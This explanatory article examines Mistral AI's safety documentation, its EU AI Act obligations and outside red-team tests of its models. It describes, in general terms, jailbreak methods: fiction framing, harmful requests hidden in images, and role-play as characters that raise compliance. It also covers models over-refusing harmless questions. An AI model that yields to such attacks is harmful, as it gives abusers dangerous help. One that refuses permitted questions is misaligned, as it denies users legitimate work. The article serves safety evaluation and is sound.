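# Mistral's safety documentation for its open-weight models and its obligations under the EU AI Act

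## Mistral, open weights and the documents that come with a model

Mistral AI is a French company that builds AI models, mainly large language models, and lets anyone download many of them. Its safety documentation consists of the papers, model descriptions and regulatory files in which it explains what the models can do, how it tested them for harm and which protections they have. Anyone who downloads a model has to run it safely themselves, with little information beyond the model itself and these documents.

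The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has since August 2025 required companies that offer general-purpose AI models to document them. These are models that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The Act adds duties for the most capable of them, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 and then use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral signed it in 2025.

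### The company and its business

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. The company released its first model, Mistral 7B, later that year and has published open models ever since. Nolan (2026) points out in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that these models have generally trailed the top American systems. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion from investors led by Samsung Electronics, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The company said in its announcement of the round, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, that it had more than 125 large enterprises as customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC.

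Downloads bring in no money by themselves. Mistral sells access to models it hosts in the cloud, along with tools for companies that want to build their own, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*. The tools on Mistral's home page are Forge for adapting a model to a customer's data, Studio for building and managing software agents, and Vibe, a ready-made agent for coding and office work. Mistral can host the models, or customers can run them on their own premises.

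Mensch told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that Mistral's annual revenue run rate was more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. The run rate is the previous month's sales multiplied by twelve, as PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains. The target for the end of 2026 was $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. Deutscher cites a similar forecast from April of $80 million a month by the end of the year, or $960 million annualized. All of these figures come from the company.

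### What Mistral gives away and what it sells

Mensch told Fortune (2025) that Mistral's approach was "as open as you can be". He said the company shares the weights, the means of running them and many findings about how it built the models, but keeps some trade secrets because its work with customers depends on them.

A model's openness depends on its licence. Mistral's catalogue lists Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Medium 3.5, which Mistral says has 128 billion parameters, comes under a modified version of the MIT licence, another standard open-source licence. The speech generator Voxtral TTS is free for non-commercial use only. OCR 4.1, which reads documents, and the coding model Codestral carry the label "Premier".

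The "premier" label once covered models with published weights. An older version of the catalogue, *Mistral technology*, offered premier models for experiments under the Mistral Research License and for production under a separate commercial licence. The list included Pixtral Large, whose weights Mistral had published. By contrast, the encyclopaedia article *Mistral AI* lists Medium 3 as proprietary, although enterprises could install it on their own premises. Mistral also rents out other companies' models, and its *Models Overview* includes GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both from Chinese companies. Given this mixture, systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI* recommends "open-weight" over "open source" as the more precise term.

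The newest flagship, Large 4, has its own licence. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that people may use, change, retrain and pass on the model, but a business that sells hosted access to models needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Ordinary products with the model built in face no further conditions, so the restriction protects Mistral's hosting income but does little to prevent misuse.

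These are the releases that matter most for the company's safety record:

| Release | Date | Licence | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Pixtral 12B | September 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | November 2024 | Mistral Research License; commercial licence for production | Yes |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Proprietary | No |
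| Large 3 and Ministral 3 | 2 December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Modified MIT | Yes |
| Large 4 | Preview 6 October 2026, weights 29 October 2026 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License (modified MIT) | Yes |

### What a download contains

A language model computes its answers from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the files containing these numbers on a public site. Mistral usually uses Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model has 119 billion parameters and takes up 242 gigabytes there. That is about two bytes per parameter, and the whole model fits on a portable drive.

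Running a large model is harder than storing it. According to Cornelißen, the standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre processors, so it can't run on an office workstation. Most teams would have to use a data centre or pay a hosting company.

Mistral sometimes publishes a model at more than one stage of its training. A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions, and developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during this later stage. Mistral (2025) released both versions of Large 3, so a downloader could start from the base model, which had not had this later training.

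People cannot tell from a model's weights which texts it was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Mistral Large 3* records that the weights are on Hugging Face and that Mistral provided no information on the data used for pretraining (the initial training) or fine-tuning (the later adjustments). Outsiders can therefore test what Large 3 does, but they would need a separate document to learn what data it was trained on.

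### Why a release cannot be recalled

Mistral can delete its page on Hugging Face, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, which keep working without any connection to the company. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, presents this as an advantage, telling Nolan that with public weights "it's impossible to cut off access". In June 2026 a US export-control directive had forced Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, to suspend two of them for nearly three weeks.

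The same property makes safety flaws harder to fix after release. Suppose testers find, a month after a release, that a model gives real help to someone planning an attack. The developer of a closed model can change it or switch it off for everybody. Mistral can publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone switch. Retiring a model also has little effect on existing copies. Mistral's (2025) documentation page for Large 3 gives 31 October 2026 as the model's deprecation date and directs new users to Large 4, but downloaded copies of Large 3 still run as before.

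This makes the period before publication the last chance to hold something back. On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a preview of Large 4, which people could use through the company's servers but could not download. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral planned to spend roughly three weeks testing the model with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before releasing the weights.

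### Which safeguards stay on the server

Some protections are part of the weights. A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them on any computer, and Mistral describes the guardrails of Large 4 as built into the model in this way. But the licence lets anyone alter the weights, and further training can weaken or remove the refusals.

Other protections are separate from the model. Mistral offers a moderation service that classifies text, and in August 2026 it introduced Shieldstral, a guard model. Mistral's *Research* page describes this work as models that check text and images against policies written in natural language. A company that hosts a model can also log requests, limit how many a user sends and close the account of someone who keeps asking for malware. None of these protections are included when someone downloads the main model. Whoever runs the copy has to add the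 filters, which someone who wants malware has no reason to do.

Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier and has promised to tighten its protections over the following months. But Cornelißen points out that people who run the weights themselves get such updates only if they download a new version.

### Red-teaming and attack success rates

To find out whether safeguards hold, developers and outside testers use red-teaming: they deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. A tester might disguise a request for a phishing email as a scene in a novel, send it to the model, and then have a person or a second model judge whether the answer is harmful. The usual result is an attack success rate:

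attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ adversarial prompts

If a model gives harmful answers to 30 out of 200 adversarial prompts, its rate of harmful answers is 15 per cent. Developers often publish a refusal rate instead, which is the share of prompts in a test set that the model declines to answer. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets.

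Subtracting such a refusal rate from 100% can give a misleading attack success rate, because a model may fail to refuse and still produce nothing useful to an attacker. Refusing can also be a mistake if the question was harmless.

Attack success rates also depend heavily on how much effort testers put in. If each attempt independently has a 3.4 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to treat similar wordings alike, so this is only a rough illustration. Two attack success rates are hard to compare unless the testers state where their prompts came from, how many tries they allowed and who judged the answers. The operator of a hosted service may notice somebody trying twenty times, but nobody monitors attempts on downloaded weights.

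### The documents and what a reader can check in them

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. It describes the model, how to run it and sometimes what tests it went through. Cards include basic facts, such as the model's size and licence, but may contain little about safety. Long stretches of Mistral's card for Large 3, for example, consist of settings for starting the model on a server and sample code for sending it images.

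Technical papers give more detail on how the developers built a model and how it scored on benchmarks, and other researchers can use them to question a method or repeat parts of it. Mistral's research page lists 21 publications, from Mistral 7B to Large 4. One of them, Shieldstral, has "Safety" as its topic. The other papers may also discuss safety, so the topic labels are only a first indication of where the company has put its effort.

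The public summary of training content is a newer kind of document. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish one, using an official template. It describes in broad terms where the training data came from, which is useful to an author or publisher who suspects that a developer used their work, but it does not let them inspect the data itself.

Mistral also keeps documentation on its AI governance hub, a part of its legal website that lists its models and how each is classified under the Act. Mistral classifies Large 3 there as a general-purpose AI model, and the entry links to an archive of files. When it launched Large 3, Mistral described the material on the hub as technical documentation for customers.

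A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, not tied to any single model. It sets out which risks the developer tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it will do when a model reaches that level. Outsiders can compare later releases against it. For example, if the developer commits to testing for help with biological weapons before every launch, a reader can look for the result.

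That result would normally appear in a system card, a longer release document in which a developer reports its safety tests, their results and the safeguards it applied. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, about a week before Mistral Large 3, is a fair comparison. It is more than a hundred pages long and covers refusals of harmful requests, attacks on the model while it works as an agent, signs of deception, and tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also explains which level of protection it chose for the model and why, although Opus 4.5 is closed and some of those protections would not carry over to a model that users can download.

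## The first releases, 2023 to 2024: what the papers and model cards said about safety

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in the last week of September 2023 by posting a magnet link on Twitter. A magnet link lets people copy a file from one another's computers, and this file held the model's weights. 404 Media published the fullest press account, *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, which explained that nobody can take such a file offline while even one person keeps sharing it.

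Mistral AI's release post, *Mistral 7B* (27 September 2023), is mostly about benchmark scores and the model's design. It covers a base model and an Instruct version, which Mistral fine-tuned on public datasets to show how easily people could adapt the base. Mistral addressed safety in two sentences, which it added after the first day. It wrote that the Instruct model "does not have any moderation mechanism" and that the company hoped to work with the community on guardrails.

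### The first outside test

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher at Bocconi University, compiled 178 questions with the model's answers. 404 Media reviewed the list, ran its own tests, and reported that the model would discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and ways to restore racial segregation in the United States, and would give instructions for suicide and murder. The model behaved erratically, giving seven steps for attacking a woman in the street but refusing to explain how to beat one's wife and suggesting a therapist.

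The list proves that the model could produce such answers but gives little idea of how often it did. 404 Media did not report what share of the 178 answers were harmful or how many questions its reporters asked. The outlet also said the tested model was the base model, whereas Röttger's later paper used the Instruct version. Harmful answers would be less surprising from a base model.

Röttger objected mainly to the lack of disclosure. He told 404 Media that Mistral had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to release them, and that if it meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. Mistral was presenting the model as an alternative to Meta's open-weight Llama 2, for which safety had been a key design principle.

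404 Media found that Mistral added its statement on moderation to the release page and Hugging Face only after the release, using an archived copy to establish this for the release page. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives a matching account. Röttger and his colleagues had sent Mistral the model's unsafe answers, and shortly afterwards the company added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated and created a version with guardrails. Mistral's first safety documentation was therefore a response to outside criticism.

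The short "Limitations" section of the Instruct model's card, Mistral AI's *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1*, repeats the wording of the release post. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* has a one-sentence notice that the model is a pretrained base model and "therefore" has no moderation mechanisms. This explains why the base model lacks moderation, but not why the Instruct model does, since that model had further training. Neither notice describes the kinds of harmful output to expect.

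### The guardrail prompt

The technical paper, *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), followed in October 2023. Its section on guardrails reports two tests.

One of them was a test of a system prompt, which is text that an application places before the user's input. In its four-sentence guardrail prompt, Mistral asks the model to be caring, respectful and truthful, to avoid harmful or prejudiced content, and to "respond with utmost utility yet securely". With this prompt, the Instruct model declined all 175 unsafe prompts it was given. Jiang and colleagues reported no results without it, so the paper does not show how many of the refusals were due to it.

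Mistral measured how its guardrail prompt affected the model's performance. On MT-Bench, a test that scores a chat model's answers out of ten, Mistral 7B's average fell from 6.84 to 6.58 with the prompt. Llama 2's longer system prompt lowered Mistral 7B's score to 6.38. Scores varied by less than 0.1 between runs, so both drops are real, though the one from Mistral's prompt is small. The paper also tests the question of how to kill a Linux process, meaning how to stop a running program. Mistral 7B answered correctly with its guardrail prompt on, while Llama 2 with its own prompt took the word "kill" literally and declined.

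Two outside teams tested the same guardrail prompt on question sets they published. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. They read every answer themselves and classified it as a full refusal, partial refusal or full compliance. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, used 100 short, blunt requests about suicide and self-harm, physical harm, illegal items, fraud and child abuse. Three trained annotators labelled each answer, and the majority label was used.

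| Test of Mistral 7B Instruct | Prompts | Without the guardrail prompt | With the guardrail prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 175 unsafe | No result given | 100% declined |
| Röttger and colleagues | 200 unsafe | 23.5% full refusals, 12.5% partial | 87.5% full refusals, 9% partial |
| Röttger and colleagues | 250 safe | 0.8% full refusals, 0.8% partial | 9.6% full refusals, 9.2% partial |
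| Vidgen and colleagues | 100 unsafe | 49% unsafe answers | 10% unsafe answers |

The prompt clearly worked, but neither team reproduced Mistral's perfect result. In Röttger's test, the model still complied fully with seven unsafe requests, including some for help with theft and fraud. It refused to argue for discrimination against Romani or non-binary people but argued for it against trans and disabled people. It also began refusing harmless questions, such as one from a film director who wanted to blow up a fake hospital on set. Röttger and colleagues concluded that system prompts were a "crude and inconsistent" way to steer these models.

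The gap between Mistral's result and the 10 per cent that Vidgen and colleagues found is too large to be chance. Mistral 7B failed on none of 175 prompts, so its true failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below about 1.7 per cent (three divided by 175, a rule of thumb for 95 per cent confidence). Either Vidgen's questions were harder, the judges were stricter, or the set-up differed. Vidgen's team used an unusual format, typing the labels "SYSTEM PROMPT" and "USER" into the text so that all 15 models got the same input. Mistral 7B may have followed the guardrails less closely as a result. Mistral did not define what counted as declining, so partial refusals could also account for some of the difference.

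Mistral's 175 questions are also hard to judge without seeing them. Mistral AI's documentation page *Safe Prompt* credits the adversarial prompts to "the community" without naming anyone. Röttger's 178 questions were circulating at the time. If Mistral had the test questions in mind when it wrote its guardrail prompt, a perfect score would be weak evidence that the prompt works on new questions.

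For a while, Mistral's documentation offered the model's answers "on demand" because some of them might upset readers. In a Hugging Face thread titled *On-demand answers available?*, the user Quetzalcoatl-homotopy asked how to get a sample of the answers and of the data behind Mistral's other safety test, but the thread shows no reply.

### Using the model as a moderator

Jiang and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B as a content filter. They wrote a "self-reflection" prompt that has the model label a question or an answer as either "acceptable" or one of three kinds of harm: illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified advice on matters such as law or medicine. On a hand-picked set of prompts, half ordinary and half adversarial, they reported a precision of 99.4 per cent and a recall of 95.6 per cent, counting acceptable prompts as the positives. They did not give the size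 of the set.

If the filter is given 1,000 acceptable prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, a recall of 95.6 per cent means that it lets 956 of the acceptable prompts through and wrongly stops 44. A precision of 99.4 per cent means that only about 6 harmful prompts also get through.

Real traffic is rarely half harmful, though. If a forum gets 100,000 posts and 1,000 are harmful, a filter with the same error rates would catch about 994 of the harmful posts. It would also block about 4,400 harmless ones, so more than four out of five blocked posts would be harmless.

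Vidgen and colleagues had much worse results with a moderation prompt from Mistral. Annotators had already marked 3,000 answers from the 15 models they tested as safe or unsafe, and the prompt labelled 45 per cent of them correctly. It caught 75 per cent of the unsafe answers but also flagged 62 per cent of the safe ones. About 80 per cent of the answers were safe, so approving every answer would have been more accurate.

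The two studies are not directly comparable. Vidgen's version of the prompt had 13 categories, while the version in Mistral's paper had three. Vidgen's task was also to judge answers to alarming questions, and a polite refusal may look suspicious because of the question before it. But judging answers is one of the uses Mistral had proposed.

### Who should provide the safeguards

Arthur Mensch responded to the criticism at a conference on 4 October 2023. "It was not a mistake", he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared a language model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. He thought the best way to make AI safe was to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what not to answer. He said "the application maker" was responsible for safe distribution,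 and that companies like Mistral should give developers the tools to do it.

Mistral had made a similar argument on the day of the release. Its statement, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), said that developers who have the weights can choose their own guardrails and editorial tone instead of accepting a provider's choices. This supports Mensch's claim that the lack of moderation was deliberate, although a general remark about guardrails is not a warning that a model will explain how to kill someone. Mistral also argued that open models let outsiders check for flaws. Röttger's test was such a check, and it led the company to change its documentation.

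Mensch's argument is strongest when the public uses a model through a business's product. A children's tutor and a tool for crime novelists need different limits, and a model with strict limits built in may serve neither well. For example, with its original system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions that Röttger and colleagues asked and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. It wouldn't say where the British prime minister's office was.

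In such a product the developer writes the system prompt and the customer can't delete it. But the model receives the prompt and the customer's message as one text, and a customer can try to get the model to ignore its instructions. Neither outside team tested this. They sent single, plainly worded requests, so the 10 per cent failure rate applies to people who don't try to get around the guardrails.

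Someone who runs downloaded weights at home is both the application maker and the user, and can leave out the guardrail prompt. Without it, tests found unsafe answers to 49 of Vidgen's 100 requests and full compliance with 128 of Röttger's 200. Mistral left the prompt off by default even on its own servers, where developers had to switch it on with the "safe_prompt" setting.

The comparison with programming languages also has a weakness, because a language model may supply the knowledge that a programmer would need to write malware. Defenders of open models replied, as 404 Media reported, that the same information was already on the internet. They may have been right about a small model like Mistral 7B. None of these tests compared its answers with web search results, so they measured how readily the model helped, not how much danger the help added.

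Mistral could have trained refusals into the weights. In Vidgen's test, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers, with or without a system prompt, and the open model Falcon 40B gave one. A determined attacker could have trained such refusals away, but that takes some skill and computing power, while leaving out a prompt takes neither. The difference matters most for people who are not attackers, such as a person in crisis, who is very unlikely to retrain a model before asking it a question. Without the guardrail prompt, Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 55 per cent of the questions about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

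Mistral's newer models refuse much more by default. According to *Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two of Mistral's 2026 models refuse 93 to 97 per cent of plainly worded forbidden requests, but comply when asked to play a character.

### Mixtral: a clearer warning, and tests for bias

In December 2023 Mistral released a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, and again published the weights before any documentation. It posted a torrent link without explanation and followed it with a blog post the next week, as VentureBeat's *Mistral shocks AI community as latest open source model eclipses GPT-3.5 performance* describes.

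Mistral AI was franker in its post *Mixtral of experts* than in the notice on Mistral 7B. It explained that developers could ban some outputs by prompting the model or training it further, and warned that otherwise the model "will just follow whatever instructions are given". *Mixtral8x7B* (2023), a third-party page that appears to copy Mistral's documentation from that month, says the models were "not tuned for safety" because Mistral wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes.

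*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, January 2024) describes how Mistral trained the Instruct version on example instructions and then on pairs of answers, one preferable to the other. Developers often use this second method, direct preference optimization, to teach refusals. The paper does not specify what made an answer preferable, and its results include no test with harmful requests.

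"Mixtral of Experts" reports two tests for social bias, which the team ran on the base model to find flaws that later training could correct. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), consists of hand-written questions about nine characteristics, including age, religion and disability. A typical question describes an old and a young person and asks which of them is forgetful, when nothing in the text gives the answer. Mixtral got 56.0 per cent right and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 51.5 per cent. Jiang and colleagues read this as less bias, but a model that is better at reading would also score higher, and Mixtral beat Llama 2 on most of the general benchmarks in the same paper.

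The other test, BOLD, has 23,679 openings for a model to continue. A program scores how positive each continuation sounds, and the testers compare the scores for different groups of people. A higher average means more positive text, and a smaller spread within a category, such as gender or race, means the model treats the groups in that category more alike.

| BOLD category | Llama 2 70B: average (spread) | Mixtral 8x7B: average (spread) |
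|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.293 (0.073) | 0.323 (0.045) |
| Profession | 0.218 (0.073) | 0.243 (0.087) |
| Religious ideology | 0.188 (0.133) | 0.144 (0.089) |
| Political ideology | 0.149 (0.140) | 0.186 (0.146) |
| Race | 0.232 (0.049) | 0.232 (0.052) |

In the caption to these figures, Jiang and colleagues say Mixtral is less biased because its spread is lower. But the spread is lower only for gender and religion, and slightly higher in the other three categories. In the main text they more accurately describe the spreads as similar. In the introduction they write that the Instruct model shows reduced bias, although the scores they give are for the base model.

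The second paper adds testing for bias but drops the first paper's testing for harmful answers. Mixtral 8x22B of 2024, the next model in the series, is the largest and most capable of the three, but its card gives developers less safety information than either paper. The card, Mistral AI's *mistral-community-Mixtral-8x22B-v0-1* on Microsoft's Azure platform, consists of a short description, six general benchmark scores and some links to sample code. Its only sentence on safety is the familiar one that a pretrained base model has no moderation mechanisms. The card has less partly because cards are shorter than papers and this one describes only a base model.

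### The moderation service of November 2024

By late 2024 Mistral offered a better tool than a four-sentence prompt. In *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), Mistral AI called guardrails around a model "critical" and made the filter it already used in its chatbot, Le Chat, available to others. The filter is a separate language model Mistral trained to classify text, with particular attention to 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese and French.

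It sorts text into nine categories, listed in Mistral AI's *Implementing System-Level Guardrails with Mistral API*: sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, dangerous and criminal content, self-harm, health, financial advice, law, and personal information. Several of these have more to do with a company's liability than with attacks. A bank, for example, may not want its chatbot to give medical advice.

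A developer's application would send a customer's message to Mistral's moderation service before passing it to the main model. The service returns a score for each category, and the application blocks the message if any score is above the developer's limit. The application can then check the main model's answer in the same way. One version of the service scores single texts, and another scores the last message of a conversation in light of the earlier ones. Earlier messages matter for a question like "How many would it take?", which is alarming after a message about sleeping pills but innocent after one about moving boxes.

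Mistral published accuracy scores for each category, but they came from an internal test set, so outsiders could not repeat the measurement.

The service does not come with a downloaded model such as Mixtral. Its classifier is a separate model, based on Mistral's small model Ministral 8B, and developers reach it through Mistral's servers. Businesses that run Mixtral themselves can use the service, but they have to send their customers' messages to Mistral. That is awkward, because in 2023 the company recommended running open models in-house to keep data private.

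Mistral has since deprecated "safe_prompt", the setting for the 2023 guardrail prompt. It now recommends Custom Guardrails, which lets developers include moderation rules in each request they send to Mistral's servers.

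## Red-team tests of the Pixtral models and other outside tests

In autumn 2024 Mistral released two models that read images as well as text, Pixtral 12B and the larger Pixtral Large. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that sells safety software for AI, published tests of both in its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025). It reported that 68 per cent of its harmful prompts drew harmful answers from the two models. The company also calculated that the models were about 60 times more likely than two leading American models to produce text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

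### How the company tested the models

Enkrypt AI tested Pixtral Large (version 25.02, from February 2025) through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from many developers, and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform. It compared them with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in the summary chart's caption as "claude-3-sonnet", the name of an older model, but this is probably a mistake, since the main text gives the version as 3.7.

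The testers wrote 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation, including grooming and blackmail, and 200 about CBRN weapons. They turned each prompt into an image paired with text. In the published examples, the image contained the harmful part of the request and the text looked innocent, so a text-only filter would have missed it. The models answered only in text.

Human reviewers judged the answers, and for the child-safety prompts they looked for implicit compliance, suggestive language and failure to end the exchange. This standard is strict, so some answers may have failed it without containing anything an abuser could use. But in the partly redacted examples, both Pixtral models answered at length and only added a note that the material was for education and prevention, which does not make the details less useful to an abuser. The report does not give the number of reviewers or how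 often they agreed.

In a press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) blamed the failures on instructions hidden in image files rather than malicious text. But the report has no results for the same requests sent as ordinary text, so it does not show how much difference the images made.

### Where "60 times" comes from

The text of the report gives two failure rates for the Mistral models, 68 per cent overall and 90 per cent for the CBRN prompts. Together these imply that the models failed on roughly half of the child-safety prompts. If every prompt counted equally, the overall rate amounts to 476 failures on 700 prompts. Subtracting 180 CBRN failures (90 per cent of 200) leaves 296 failures on 500 child-safety prompts, or 59 per cent. If Enkrypt AI instead gave the two categories equal weight, the child-safety rate would be 46 per cent.

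One-sixtieth of that is between 0.8 and 1 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would therefore have given harmful answers to only four or five of the 500 prompts each. A ratio becomes very unstable when one of its numbers is this small. Suppose Pixtral Large gave 300 harmful answers out of 500:

| Harmful answers from the comparison model | Its rate | Ratio | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
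| 1 of 500 | 0.2% | 300 times | 59.8 points |
| 5 of 500 | 1% | 60 times | 59 points |
| 10 of 500 | 2% | 30 times | 58 points |
| 50 of 500 | 10% | 6 times | 50 points |

As the number of failures rises from one to ten, the ratio falls from 300 to 30, while the difference in rates hardly changes. At five failures, a reviewer who changed their mind about a single answer would move the ratio to 50 or 75. Chance has an even larger effect, because a model that fails on five of 500 prompts could have a true failure rate from about 0.3 to 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The ratio could then be from 26 to 185.

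The range of 18 to 40 for CBRN content looks wide for the same reason. The summary page gives a factor of 40 for the two Mistral models, and the detailed findings give a factor of 18 for Pixtral Large, with no explanation of the difference. If the Mistral failure rate is 90 per cent, a factor of 18 means that the comparison model failed on ten of 200 prompts, and a factor of 40 means that it failed on four or five, so the whole gap could be due to about six answers.

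The 90 per cent figure is more informative than either ratio, because a model that answers nine out of ten such prompts has almost no working defence against this kind of attack, however its competitors perform.

### Limits of the comparison

Enkrypt AI sells a platform that detects, removes and monitors AI risks, and its report recommends automated testing, guardrails and monitoring. The company therefore has a reason to prefer the most alarming figure, and it put "60 times" at the top of the report, but this doesn't show that the rates are wrong.

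The choice of models is a bigger problem. According to the press release, the company tested several models that handle images, but the report covers only Mistral's two, with GPT-4o and Claude for comparison. Harshangi (2025), the company's technology chief, wrote in *Multimodal AI at Risk* that the risks "aren't unique to Mistral". Without results for another company's open-weight models, such as Meta's or Alibaba's, the report cannot show whether Mistral was unusual among companies that publish weights.

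Filters on their developers' servers may also have helped GPT-4o and Claude. The report does not specify whether the testers had turned on the optional filters that Mistral or Amazon offered. If they hadn't, the comparison is weak evidence of how well each company trained its model, but it is still a fair measure of what customers got with the default settings.

The prompt sets were large enough to show that the Mistral models failed often, since a rate of 90 per cent on 200 prompts has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A greater concern is whether the prompts were varied enough, because the two published examples, one from each set, use the same trick. Testers learn less from hundreds of prompts that share a weakness than from hundreds of independent ones. The testing company withheld nearly all of its prompts and answers, which is reasonable for this material but prevents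 anyone else from repeating the test. It also gave no evidence on whether the weapons information would have worked in practice.

### Mistral's reply and its pledge on child safety

In its reply to Euronews, Mistral did not dispute the figures. Davies's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the report in detail. The spokesperson added that Mistral was working with Thorn, a charity that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, on red-teaming for child sexual abuse material. Amazon, which hosted Pixtral Large, stressed collaboration on safety measures, according to a one-line paraphrase in ITEdgeNews' *Enkrypt AI releases major safety report exposing novel multimodal attack*.

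A Thorn spokesperson, however, told Davies that the charity was not working with Mistral on any red-teaming at the time, although the two were in discussions. Mistral may have been referring to the broader pledge it had made with Thorn a year earlier.

Thorn (2024) announced that pledge on 23 April 2024 with the organisation All Tech Is Human. Mistral was one of nine companies to sign, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention*, the company commits to:

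- red-team its models for child sexual abuse and exploitation material
- assess models and fix any problems before hosting them on its platforms, and reassess those it already hosts
- add a child-safety section to its model cards
- publish reports on its progress.

Much of the pledge is about generated images, which the Pixtral models can't produce. But its definition of exploitation material includes grooming text and sexual extortion text, both of which Enkrypt AI tested for. Mistral released both Pixtral models after signing. If it assessed them as promised, its tests either missed the weakness or did not lead to an adequate fix. The pledge page gives no test results that would show what happened. One sentence on the page still contains a placeholder where the name of a Thorn document belongs.

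Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) covers April 2024 to April 2025 and lists Mistral among eight companies making their first annual report. The reporting period ended just before the Pixtral tests came out.

Responsibility can shift when another company, such as Amazon, hosts a model. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), in force since 28 November 2025, does not apply to products on partners' infrastructure or to open-source models. Under those terms, someone using a Mistral model through Amazon's Bedrock service would have to follow Amazon's rules. Amazon is one of the eight companies reporting to Thorn, so it has made its own commitments. For someone who downloads Pixtral 12B, the only terms are those of the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict harmful uses.

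### Role-play and the newer models

Other comparative tests support the finding that Mistral's models refused less than most. They came last in three tests that included other developers' open-weight models, and beat only one model in a fourth. But none of these tests found a gap as large as 60-fold, and Mistral's models were sometimes only slightly more likely to give harmful answers than the next-worst developer's.

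The newest of the four, *Hannibal Mistral*, covers Large 3, Medium 3.5 and several smaller models. The tester took 30 of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden requests. A program scored how harmful each answer was, with a maximum of 1, and the tester checked some of the worst answers by hand.

Mistral's models had improved on plain requests. The 8-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3, from December 2025, refused 77 per cent of them. Medium 3.5 and the March 2026 version of Mistral Small refused 93 to 97 per cent, about the same as other companies' open models. The test used 30 prompts, so the difference between 93 and 97 per cent is a single answer.

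The tester then repeated the requests and asked the models to answer as a particular character. The average harm score of every Mistral model rose to between 0.45 and 0.51. The two newest had scored between 0.03 and 0.04 on plain requests. Open models from Meta, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba stayed at about 0.04 on average, and the highest single result among them was 0.17. Villains had the strongest effect, but heroes such as Gandalf also made the Mistral models more compliant. The method also worked on Mistral's chat service, sometimes after a few attempts, and the tester reported this to the company.

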